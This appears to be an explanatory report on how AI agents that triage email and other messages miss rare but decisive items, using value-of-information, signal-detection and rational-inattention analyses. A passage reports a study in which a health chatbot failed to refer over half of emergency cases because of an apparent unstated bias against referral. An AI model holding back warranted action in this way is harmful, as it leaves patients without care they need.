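# How AI Agents That Filter Information Miss Rare but Decisive Items

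## What a triaging agent does, and what it can miss

A triaging agent is an AI system that decides which incoming items a person or organisation sees, in what order and in what form. The items may be emails, chat messages, invoices, calendar changes, software alerts or posts in a feed. The person or organisation is the agent's principal, a term from law and economics for someone on whose behalf another party acts.

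Spam filters have sorted mail for decades, but they make a narrow judgement that is much the same for every recipient. A triaging agent has to judge whether a message matters now to the person it works for, which depends on what that person already knows, what they plan to do and what they can still change. An agent can judge this well for nearly all of a person's mail and still miss the one message that would have changed an important decision. How such agents learn and what their makers measure both give reason to expect this kind of error in particular.

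### The products of autumn 2026

Three large AI companies launched agents of this sort within about six weeks, starting with Meta on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that connects to a person's email, calendar or health information and can control them on command.

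OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, presents them as always-on agents that can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026), which drew on OpenAI's help pages, reports that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. The tools for this background research are read-only, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), so a dot can look at things without changing them.

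A dot usually gives its principal a suggestion, sometimes with the work partly done. In one demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and offers two food deliveries with prices. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include an unexpected increase in an internet bill and a television that now costs $300 less than the user paid a few weeks earlier. These are good catches, but they are events of a familiar type that a designer could have listed in advance.

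Anthropic's Claude Duet, which opened to a waitlist of paying American subscribers on 21 October, is the most openly focused on triage. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the company designed it to judge which matters need the principal now, which can wait and when to ask before acting. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items across the principal's connected apps. For the rest of the day it monitors those apps and sends a message only when something needs attention. The product page, *Claude Duet*, lists more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack (workplace chat) and QuickBooks (accounting).

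Anthropic's sample brief, written for a café business, shows how much the agent leaves out. It has five entries: a job candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m.; a customer wants changes to a $410,000 renewal; a health permit for a new café in Chicago needs the owner's approval and $640; investors meet on Thursday; and 27 delivery orders went wrong over the weekend. The Chicago entry draws on a checklist of 41 tasks, which the agent sums up as 33 done or on track, seven that it is watching and one that needs the owner today. It also reports that the espresso machine will now arrive on 10 November for an opening on the 14th, and adds, "Tight, but it works." The owner can disagree with that judgment because the brief gives the dates, but has only a count to go on for most of the other tasks.

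Mail programs such as Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail offer narrower versions of the same service. They sort messages by estimated importance and can summarize threads.

Muse and dots were already popular with consumers by late October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026). Individual subscribers at first needed OpenAI's Pro plan to use dots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that the feature takes a great deal of computing, and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. After gains in efficiency, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan on 2 December at no extra charge. The cost of computing also limits how often an agent can check for new information.

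### From arrival to response

An item passes through six steps between its arrival and the principal's reaction, and it can be lost at any of them. In a product built on a large language model, several steps may happen in a single pass, in which the model reads a batch of messages and writes the brief. It still helps to distinguish the steps, because losses at different steps have different remedies.

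| Step | What the agent does | The miss it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Fetches new items from the connected apps | The item never reaches the agent, or reaches it too late |
| Score | Estimates how likely each item is to matter | The item looks ordinary and gets a low score |
| Select | Applies a threshold, or keeps the top of a ranking | The item scores fairly well and falls just short |
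| Summarise | Shortens items and merges related ones | The item gets through without the detail that mattered |
| Deliver | Sends a brief or an alert at a chosen time | The item arrives after the last moment to act |
| Learn | Adjusts to what the principal opened, answered or dismissed | The agent learns to hold back the next item of the same kind |

An agent can miss an item during collection, before it has judged anything. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that Duet reviews connected accounts every few hours. More frequent reviews would use up the subscriber's allowance faster. If the gap is four hours, a message waits two hours on average before the agent reads it, and one that needs an answer within an hour will usually expire first. Better judgement would not prevent this. The agent may also receive only part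 of what is there. A writer on longform.social missed a reply because a tool had passed on an incomplete set of data.

An agent can select items by threshold or by rank. With a fixed threshold, it shows every item whose estimated probability of being decisive is above a set level, so the brief grows in a busy week and shrinks in a quiet one. With a ranking, it shows a fixed number of items, say five, so the brief stays the same length. That makes the brief pleasant to read, but the sixth most urgent message on a busy Monday goes unseen, though it would have led the brief on a calm Thursday. Emergencies also tend to arrive together (a failed delivery produces an angry customer and a cash shortfall), so a fixed-length brief is most likely to omit urgent items when the principal most needs to see them.

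Summaries compress the material further. Anthropic's help pages suggest using scheduled tasks in its Cowork product for daily briefings, such as a summary of the past 24 hours of Slack messages, emails or calendar events. Anthropic's *Build a daily briefing across your tools* describes a briefing in which the agent orders the material by priority and merges what it finds in several tools into single items. One sample item combines a 15% fall in the speed at which sales are moving forward with a related discussion in the sales team's chat. Merging them can help, since neither means much alone. But the agent must also choose what the merged item is about, and it may leave out whatever it treats as background.

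The last step is learning from feedback. OpenAI says that dots do this continuously, and that they pick up more of a person's preferences and ways of thinking the longer they work with that person. This should work well for things that come up every day, because the principal reacts to dozens of examples. An event that comes up once a year gives the agent almost nothing to learn from, and if the agent holds the item back, the agent gets no feedback on it at all.

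### Counting the misses

In a simple example, a principal receives 1,000 messages a week, each of which takes a minute to read. One is a decisive item, meaning it would change what the principal does, with a large gain or an avoided loss as a result. If the principal does not get it in time, the loss is worth 500 minutes of the principal's time. The other 999 messages are worth nothing. Real mail includes plenty of messages of middling value, but the extreme case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Stating the loss in minutes makes it directly comparable to reading time.

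The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are decisive, here one in 1,000, or 0.1%. The attention budget is how many items the principal can review, or how many minutes they can spend, in a given period. Here it is 20 messages, or 20 minutes, a week. A miss is a decisive item that the agent does not bring to the principal in time. A false alarm is an item the agent brings that was not worth the attention it took. Even a perfect agent that fills the budget will produce 19 false alarms a week, which take 19 minutes in total, while a single miss loses the principal 500 minutes.

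Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of decisive items that the agent shows. The example has one decisive item a week, so recall in any single week is either 0% or 100%, and it is only informative over many weeks. An agent that shows 45 of the 50 decisive items over 50 weeks has a recall of 90%. Its five misses lead to 2,500 lost minutes, an average of 50 minutes a week.

| What the principal does | Reading time per week | Average loss from misses | Total cost |
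|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 1,000 messages | 1,000 min | 0 min | 1,000 min |
| Reads nothing | 0 min | 500 min | 500 min |
| Reads 20 that an agent with 90% recall picks | 20 min | 50 min | 70 min |
| Reads 20 that an agent with 50% recall picks | 20 min | 250 min | 270 min |
| Reads 20 that an agent with 0% recall picks | 20 min | 500 min | 520 min |

The case for using an agent is strong on these figures. Reading everything takes 1,000 minutes a week (almost 17 hours), twice the loss it prevents, so refusing to filter is also a mistake. A good agent cuts the total to 70 minutes.

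Even with the agent in the bottom row, which never shows the decisive item, reading time and losses add up to about half the time it takes to read everything. Someone who used to read the whole inbox and now reads 20 messages saves 980 minutes a week with any of the three agents, and will feel the same relief. The agents differ only in their losses, which range from 50 to 500 minutes and which the principal cannot see.

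### The measure and the interest

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what the people it serves want. When the items that matter are rare, a triaging agent can do well on the measure it was given and still fail the interest it serves. An agent that labels every message in the example unimportant is right 999 times in 1,000, so its accuracy, the share of messages it classifies correctly, is 99.9%, but its recall is zero. Few designers would rely on accuracy alone, but minutes saved has the same defect, as the table shows. The share of delivered messages that the principal opens may have it too, because a well-chosen set of interesting but inconsequential messages can score highly. An agent can fail in this way without being deceptive or even badly built, if the measure covers only the items on display and the principal's interest extends to the rest.

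Principals complain about false alarms because they see them on the screen and waste a minute on each. They often don't notice a miss, because the agent never showed them the item. Suppose the morning brief for the café business had left out the candidate whose other offer expired at 6 p.m. The owner would eventually learn that the candidate had gone elsewhere, but candidates do that for many reasons, such as pay or a shorter commute, so the owner would have no reason to go back and look for an unread message from that morning. Some misses do come to light, for instance when the sender telephones or a penalty notice refers to an earlier letter. Missed opportunities are less likely to, because the person who offered one can offer it to somebody else.

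Owen (2026), in *What Claude Duet means for your workday*, advises users to treat the brief as a second opinion and to keep scanning the inbox themselves. This is sensible for the first week or two, but as a permanent habit it takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people gradually stop doing it (the technology writer M.G. Siegler has described giving up checking an inbox). A partial check takes less time but finds very little. Suppose the principal reads 50 of the 980 withheld messages each week, picked at random. In a week when the agent has missed the decisive item, the check has about a one in twenty chance of finding it. An agent with 90% recall would miss the item one week in ten, so the principal would spend 50 minutes every week and find a missed item roughly once in four years.

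## How much a message is worth: the value of information

The running example assumed that a missed message causes a loss of 500 minutes. A real agent has to estimate an item's worth before its principal has seen it, and decision theory has a standard method for this. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* credits the method to Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who introduced it in 1966. Xu's *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back further, at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

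On this definition, an item is worth the expected utility of the best action after seeing it, minus the expected utility of the action the principal would otherwise have taken. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the principal, and here it can be counted in dollars or minutes. In symbols:

V(m) = maxₐ E[u(a) | m] − E[u(a₀) | m]

Here m is the message, a is any action open to the principal, and a₀ is the action they would take without the message. E[… | m] is an average over everything that might be true, given the message.

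Both terms use the probabilities that hold after the message arrives. Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that the colloquial definition can mislead. It measures the value of information as the change in expected value from before to after learning something. A letter announcing a lawsuit makes its reader's prospects look much worse, so this definition would give the letter a negative value, even though the reader is far better off knowing about the lawsuit in time to answer it.

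Probability Management illustrates the idea with an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going out without an umbrella costs $50 on average. Suppose an umbrella costs $20. Without a forecast, the sensible choice is to buy one. With a perfect forecast, the person buys one only if it is going to rain, which costs $2 on average, so the forecast is worth $18. All of that value comes from forecasts of dry weather, each of which saves $20. The more dramatic forecast, rain, is worth nothing because the person would have bought the umbrella anyway.

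The same holds for any item that changes no action, however interesting it is, because the two terms of the formula are equal and their difference is zero. People also read for pleasure, and a friend's holiday photographs are a good reason to open a message, but the principal loses little if the photographs wait until the weekend.

Apart from the time it takes to read, information never has negative value to a principal who uses it well, because the principal can always ignore it. Information used badly can do harm. In Xu's example, a driver sees a truck in the next lane brake and moves over, without considering that the truck may have braked for a car hidden behind it. The driver would have been safer not looking at the truck. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on an item's value, as Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.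 The principal gets the full value only if the item arrives with enough context to act on it correctly.

### A newsletter and a letter

Suppose two messages arrive. One is a newsletter that the principal opens 90% of the time and that never changes what they do. The other is a letter from an unknown sender, and the principal opens letters like it 10% of the time. This letter has a 2% chance of being a real legal claim, which would cost $10,000 if ignored and $500 if answered.

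If the principal never sees the letter, the expected cost is 2% of $10,000, or $200. If they see it, they can tell whether the claim is real and answer it if it is, which lowers the expected cost to 2% of $500, or $10. Seeing the letter is worth the difference, $190.

| | Newsletter | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal opens it | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that it changes what they do | 0% | 2% |
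| Gain if it does | none | $9,500 |
| Value of seeing it | $0 | $190 |
| Rank by opens | 1 | 2 |
| Rank by value | 2 | 1 |

The two rankings are opposite. An agent can read the opening rate from its records, but to calculate the value it needs estimates of a probability and a loss, and the principal may have to supply the loss. These estimates can be rough, however. If the true chance of a claim were 0.2%, a tenth of the estimate, the letter would still be worth $19 and outrank the newsletter.

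The letter is worth $190 only if the principal reads it. If the agent just leaves it in a list, and the principal opens one in ten such letters, listing it is worth only $19. Part of the agent's job is therefore to explain why an item might matter.

The same calculation applies to the running example. A message picked at random from the 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of saving 500 minutes, so seeing it is worth half a minute. Reading it takes a full minute, so reading everything takes twice as much time as it saves. The 20 messages picked by an agent with 90% recall are worth an average of 22.5 minutes each. Comparing an item's expected value with the attention it takes also sets the threshold for showing it.

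### What delay costs

A message's value depends on when the principal sees it, as well as whether they do. Most messages lose value gradually or at a deadline, so an agent that decides when to deliver them needs to know how quickly each one loses value.

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel worked out how much an email message is worth, in research at Microsoft Research. They started from the expected cost of delayed action, which is the expected utility of the best action now minus that of the best action at some later time. The measure came from Vista, an earlier system that used it to choose which possible faults to show its operators, according to *Time-Critical Reasoning* (1997). Researchers had also applied it in emergency medicine.

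Working out the best action for every email at every hour is impractical, so Horvitz and colleagues assigned each message a probability of belonging to each of several classes, and gave each class a constant rate of loss per hour of delay. The average of these rates, weighted by the probabilities, is the message's expected criticality. Multiplying it by the hours of delay gives the expected loss from reviewing the message late.

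A message might have a 10% chance of belonging to a class that loses the principal 60 minutes for every hour of delay, and a 90% chance of belonging to one that loses them a single minute. Its expected criticality is 6 + 0.9 = 6.9 minutes per hour. If the principal would next check their mail in two hours, an alert now saves 13.8 minutes. If the interruption loses them five minutes, the net value is 8.8 minutes and the agent should send the alert. During a presentation, an interruption might lose them 30 minutes, in which case the agent should wait. The researchers proposed estimating this loss from the principal's calendar, their computer use and the sound in the room.

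An alert's value in this scheme depends on when the principal would have looked without one. In 1999 people still read their own mail, so they would have looked within hours. A principal who leaves the inbox to an agent may not look for days. If the message above waits 48 hours, the expected loss is 331 minutes. The more a principal relies on the agent, the longer this delay and the greater the expected loss from each missed message.

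Horvitz and colleagues tested their estimates of criticality on 200 messages that one of them had received over three days and scored by hand. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9, which is impressive for the time. But at a base rate of one decisive item in 1,000 messages, a sample of 200 would usually contain none, so the result mainly shows how well the classifier ordered everyday mail. The classifier used clues that remain sensible, such as whether the message went to one person or a list, whether the principal had replied to the sender before, and whether it contained phrases like "as soon as possible". A claim from a stranger, written in calm legal prose, has few of these features.

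A constant rate of loss also fits deadlines badly, and Horvitz and colleagues noted that the true cost may not rise in a straight line. The cost of missing news about a meeting builds up before the meeting and grows more slowly once it is over. Suppose the claim letter arrives on Monday and the answer is due by 5 p.m. on Friday. Seeing the letter is worth $190 while there is still time to write the answer, and nothing after that, because the $10,000 is then lost either way. Waiting from Monday to Wednesday therefore loses nothing, but waiting from Friday morning to Saturday loses the full $190.

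An agent that scores the letter on arrival, by how much a few hours' delay would matter, will therefore rank it near the bottom. That ranking is correct on Monday and becomes a miss only if the agent never scores the letter again. As a remedy, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, propose storing a "decision window" with each open matter, the deadline by which the user must act, and using it to trigger a reminder. They have specified this part of their system but not yet built it.

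### Why items cannot be valued one at a time

The value of an item also depends on what the principal already knows. Anthropic's sample brief for the café business includes a permit that needs the owner's approval. That item would be worth nothing to an owner who had already approved the permit by phone. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of a signal as the value of the signal combined with what the person already knows, minus the value of that knowledge alone. A program that reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist may be very accurate and still have a marginal value close to zero.

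An agent can therefore get better at finding important items without becoming more useful, if the principal would have heard about those items anyway. Repetition can even do harm, because people tend to treat two reports as independent evidence when both rest on the same source. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. An owner who hears a rumour from a supplier, and then reads it in a brief that drew on the same supplier's email, may become more confident in it without any new evidence.

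The value of a message depends on circumstances as well as knowledge. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an agent that notices three things at almost the same time: an urgent warning from a workplace system, several messages from relatives about something at the children's school, and signs that its user has been sitting still for hours. The warning comes first, a reminder to move can wait until the user takes a break, and the family messages can go into a later summary. If the messages reported that a child had been hurt at school and was on the way to hospital, they would come first, and the agent might send the work warning to a colleague. In this report's terms, the principal gains less from seeing the warning when a colleague can deal with the fault, even though the fault is just as serious.

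A harder case is a pair of items that are nearly worthless separately but decisive together. Amin and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients, the same base rate as in the 1,000 messages. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has assessed the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%, because healthy patients are so numerous that most flags are false. If both raise a flag, and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above, say, 50%, neither flag alone changes what the doctor does, so each has a value of zero by the formula. Both flags together would justify treatment, which may save the patient's life.

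The same can happen in an inbox. Suppose one supplier payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. One flag might be an email asking to change the supplier's bank details, and the other a colleague's chat message saying that the supplier has stopped answering the phone. With the same error rates, either flag alone raises the chance of fraud to only 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify holding up a payment. An agent that scores items separately would withhold both messages.

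Trial and error will not easily correct this, because showing either the remark or the bank request gains nothing while the agent withholds the other. The agent also cannot try every combination with equal care, since 1,000 messages form 499,500 pairs. It needs some idea of which items concern the same person, company or event, and personal records make that difficult. Cheng and colleagues imagine a user who asks where they were when their mother was last in hospital. No single record answers the question, because the evidence is spread over a family chat, a bank transfer, a photograph and a hospital registration slip. The word "mom" in these records may also refer to either of two people.

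Horvitz and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem when they considered combining several messages into one alert. They added up the messages' separate values, but warned that this might overstate the total because messages that arrive in sequence often cover the same matter. Adding the separate values of the two signs of fraud would instead give a total that is far too low.

### When it is right to miss something

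A good agent need not catch everything, because attention is limited. A branch of economics called rational inattention studies what people should ignore. Its founding paper, *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), treats a person as a communication channel of limited capacity, so the person's actions can respond to events only as far as information about them gets through. The underlying concern goes back at least to 1971, when Herbert Simon remarked that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention" (quoted in Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*).

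*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the idea to a choice among a few options. Before choosing, a person can find out anything about any option, but reducing uncertainty takes attention, roughly in proportion to the number of yes-or-no questions needed. The best strategy is to learn only what is worth the attention. A person who follows it never chooses some of the options, even when one of them would have been best.

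In one of their examples, a traveller can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0, and the train always pays 0.5. The speeds of the buses have a correlation of −0.4, so when one is slow the other is usually fast, but there is a 15% chance that both are slow and the train is best. At an information cost of 0.4, the traveller should still ignore the train and try to find out which bus is faster.

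Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) give a condition, set out by Maćkowiak and colleagues, for when a person can safely leave an option out of the "consideration set", the short list of options they actually think about. In each state of the world, an option's score is the exponential of the ratio of its payoff to the cost of information. The option can be left out if its score divided by the average score of the options on the list, weighted by how often the person picks each, is below one when averaged over all states. For the train, the result is about 0.94, so it can be left out.

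The same reasoning applies to mail. Suppose the unknown letter had a one in 100,000 chance of being a real claim instead of one in 50. Seeing it would be worth about ten cents, so if a minute of the principal's time is worth a dollar, the agent should withhold it. Among 100,000 principals who each receive such a letter, one will lose $10,000 instead of $500. Showing the letter to all of them would have taken $100,000 worth of their time to save $9,500. The agent was right to withhold it even from the principal who lost the money, though that principal will understandably be angry.

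The argument also applies to disasters. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2014) model people who have a limited capacity to process information and prepare for both normal times and a rare event. If they attend to both, they do best by dividing their attention so that the loss from bad decisions in each case, multiplied by the probability of that case, is equal. If the event is 1,000 times rarer than normal times, the expected loss when it occurs is therefore 1,000 times larger. So a huge loss after a rare event does not by itself prove that anyone allocated attention badly.

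But their formula also takes the harm from mistakes into account. Suppose a person can process four bits of information, and each bit devoted to a situation halves the typical error in it. If the rare event is 1,000 times less likely than the normal situation and mistakes are equally harmful in both, the rare event should get no attention. If mistakes in the rare event are 500 times as harmful, it should get 1.75 of the four bits, nearly half. Rational inattention therefore justifies ignoring rare events, but not as a general rule when mistakes in them are very harmful.

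*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that people with little time to think should give extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. If they instead imagine 20 possible results of ignoring the letter, each drawn according to its probability, they have a 67% chance of missing the 2% case and concluding that the letter was worthless.

Who bears the losses matters just as much. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, people whose losses are limited prepare even less for rare events, because they do not bear the worst of the damage. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt discuss the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, in which the company's management had limited liability and the staff found no instructions in the emergency manual for venting a reactor without electricity. The published version of their work, *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events*, likewise concludes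 that limited liability reduces preparation and creates inefficiencies. The maker of a triaging agent is in a similar position, since it may lose a subscriber over a missed claim but will not usually pay the $10,000.

A miss is justified, then, if showing the item was worth less than the attention it would have taken, given what the agent could have known at the time and counting the principal's losses in full. It is neglect if the agent never weighed those losses, or weighed somebody else's instead. The scarce attention is mainly the principal's. An agent can read all 1,000 messages far more cheaply than a person can, although the computing still costs money, so under this theory, withholding an unpromising letter is much easier to justify than failing to examine one.

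It is rarely clear from one miss which kind it was, but changing the stakes can make it clear. Matějka and McKay prove that multiplying every payoff by some number has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the cost of information by that number, so a rationally inattentive agent looks more carefully when more is at stake. Suppose the claim in the letter were for $1 million instead of $10,000, with the same 2% chance of being real and the same $500 cost of answering. Seeing the letter would now be worth almost $20,000, but an agent that ranks by opens would still put it below the newsletter.

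## Where to set the threshold when decisive items are rare

An agent's scores are imperfect, so some ordinary messages will score higher than some decisive ones, and any cutoff will produce misses, false alarms or both. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how many of each to expect and where to set the cutoff. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, and David Green and John Swets explained it for psychologists in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

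### Telling messages apart, and choosing to show them

Suppose an agent scores every message by how much it resembles a decisive one. The scores of ordinary messages form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of decisive messages form a bell curve of the same width with a higher average. The agent's separation, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. If d′ is 2, a random decisive message outscores a random ordinary one 92% of the time, but the curves still overlap considerably.

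The agent also needs a criterion, the score above which it shows a message. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of the decisive curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the ordinary curve above it. Lowering the criterion raises both rates.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. With a separation of 2, an agent that shows 5% of ordinary messages catches 64% of decisive ones. If it shows 42% of ordinary messages, it catches 96%. Both points lie on the same curve because the agent shows messages more readily but is no better at telling decisive ones from ordinary ones. Raising the whole curve requires a larger separation.

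### Deriving the threshold

If a message in the running example has a probability p of being decisive, showing it saves 500p minutes on average and takes one minute of reading. The agent should therefore show it whenever p is above a threshold of 1/500, or 0.2%.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the general rule for a choice between acting and holding back. Acting is right when p is at least

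p* = C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Each C is the extra time lost to that error compared with the right choice. A false alarm loses one minute. A miss loses 499 minutes rather than 500, because the principal would have spent one minute reading the decisive message anyway. The threshold is again 1/500, or 0.2%.

This is a very low threshold. A message that is 99.5% likely to be ordinary still belongs in the brief, because the remaining 0.5% chance is worth two and a half minutes.

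To apply the threshold to scores, the agent has to convert it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is decisive are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the message's score is among decisive messages than among ordinary ones. The base-rate odds are 1 to 999, and the odds at the threshold are 1 to 499. The likelihood ratio that leads from one to the other, usually written β, is

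β = 999 / 499 ≈ 2

If rarity were the only consideration, a score would have to be 999 times as common among decisive messages as among ordinary ones to meet the threshold. The harm of missing a decisive message lowers that requirement by a factor of 499, so the score only has to be about twice as common.

For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a score x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the criterion:

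x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, where the evidence is evenly balanced. The second term raises or lowers the criterion depending on how rare decisive items are and how serious each kind of error is. With a separation of 2, the criterion is 1 + 0.35 = 1.35.

An agent that maximises accuracy, by contrast, treats both errors as equally bad, so it shows a message only if the message is more likely than not to be decisive. This rule keeps the full factor of 999 and puts the criterion at 4.45, far above the average decisive message's score of 2.

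| Rule, with a separation of 2 | Recall | Messages shown per week | Total cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | 0% | 0 | 500 min |
| Maximise accuracy (threshold 50%) | 0.7% | 0.01 | 496 min |
| Show the top 20 | 47% | 20 | 283 min |
| Show the top 50 | 64% | 50 | 232 min |
| Minimise cost (threshold 0.2%) | 74% | 90 | 218 min |
| Show everything | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 min |

The accuracy-maximising agent, like the agent that labels every message unimportant, is about 99.9% accurate and nearly useless, since it shows roughly one message every 88 weeks. It estimates the probabilities correctly. A message with the average score for decisive messages has only a 0.7% chance of being decisive, so it is probably unimportant. Hiding it is still wrong, because showing it is worth more than three and a half minutes.

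A threshold close to the best one works almost as well. Compared with the cost-based rule, a principal who reads at most 50 messages loses only 14 minutes a week, and one who keeps to the earlier budget of 20 loses 65. The loss rises to 278 minutes under the accuracy rule, whose threshold is off by a factor of 250.

If a miss loses the user 5,000 minutes instead of 500, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the agent catches 96% of decisive messages by showing about 42% of the mail. The total time lost is 601 minutes, less than if the user read everything, but most people would expect a filter to remove more of the mail.

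The 0.2% threshold depends only on the time lost to each kind of error, so it stays the same when decisive messages become more common, but the criterion should change. Suppose the café owner is opening a new branch and five messages in 1,000 are decisive that week. A given score now implies a higher probability that a message is decisive, so the criterion should drop from 1.35 to 0.54, which means showing about 300 messages. The owner loses 478 minutes that week with the new criterion and 734 with the old one. An agent with a fixed cutoff on its scores is therefore too strict in the weeks when decisive messages are most common.

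### What a better threshold cannot fix

Once the threshold is right, the remaining losses come from poor separation.

| Separation (d′) | Recall at the 0.2% threshold | Messages shown per week | Total cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 117 | 405 min |
| 2 | 74% | 90 | 218 min |
| 3 | 90% | 43 | 94 min |

At a separation of 2, switching from the accuracy rule to the cost-based rule saves 278 minutes a week and requires changing only one number. No threshold at that separation brings the loss below 218 minutes a week. Raising the separation to 3 saves another 124 minutes, and the agent shows fewer than half as many messages. With a budget of 50 messages, the same increase raises recall from 64% to 91%. But better separation requires better information, such as who the sender is, what the principal is planning and what other messages contain. The agent imagined earlier, which caught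 90% of decisive items with only 20 messages a week, would need a separation of about 3.4.

These figures assume that both curves have the same width, which may not be true. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well three language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Across 168,000 trials of factual questions, the curve for right answers was wider in every condition. Decisive messages could easily vary more than ordinary ones too, with some obvious and others almost undetectable. Suppose their curve is two-thirds wider than the ordinary one, and a random decisive message still outscores a random ordinary one 92% of the time. Showing the top 50 then catches 74% of decisive messages instead of 64%, but matching the 96% recall of the high-stakes example requires showing 60% of the mail instead of 42%.

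Researchers have tried to tell a bad threshold from poor separation in emergency triage cases. Early in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on patient cases written by physicians. For more than half of the emergencies, it failed to send the patient to an emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused 576 of these cases, including 64 emergencies. They asked several language models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health.

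All the models ranked the cases well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time, a separation of about 2.3 to 3.3. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other model families caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%. They conclude that much of the failure came from an unstated preference against referring patients rather than an inability to recognise emergencies.

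The numbers support that conclusion only in part. Even with a separation of 2.3, the bottom of the range, a false-alarm rate of 10% should correspond to a hit rate of about 85%, not the observed 48%. The instruction about costs also raised GPT-5-mini's hit rate without adding unnecessary referrals, whereas a lower criterion would have raised both. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service fell below the curve and suggest that it may not have followed any single consistent trade-off. They could not check because that version is no longer available. If they are right, the model's recommendations did not use some of the information in its estimates, and neither medical training nor a lower threshold would have fully fixed the problem.

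Emergencies were also far more common in this test, at one in nine cases, than decisive messages are in the example. A hospital might accept a false-alarm rate of 12%, but in the example that rate would put 120 ordinary messages in the principal's brief every week.

### Why people miss rare things

Human searchers have a similar problem with rare targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran an experiment that resembled an X-ray search of airport baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Later research found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

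Searchers can miss a much larger share of targets when those targets are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examined millions of trials from a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, as the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Performance depended on how rare each kind of item was. An inbox may be similar, since urgent messages can be fairly common overall while any particular kind, such as a legal claim from a stranger, almost never arrives.

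Some of the prevalence effect is reasonable. When targets become rarer, a searcher who wants to be right as often as possible should demand stronger evidence, as the accuracy-maximising agent does. Suppose the people in Wolfe's experiment also raised false alarms on 7% of empty images when half of all images contained a target, which would put their separation at about 3. Maximising accuracy would then have meant missing 23% of targets at 10% prevalence and 53% at 1%. They actually missed 16% and 30%. On that assumption, they demanded less evidence than maximising accuracy required, but still far too much for an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than reopening a bag.

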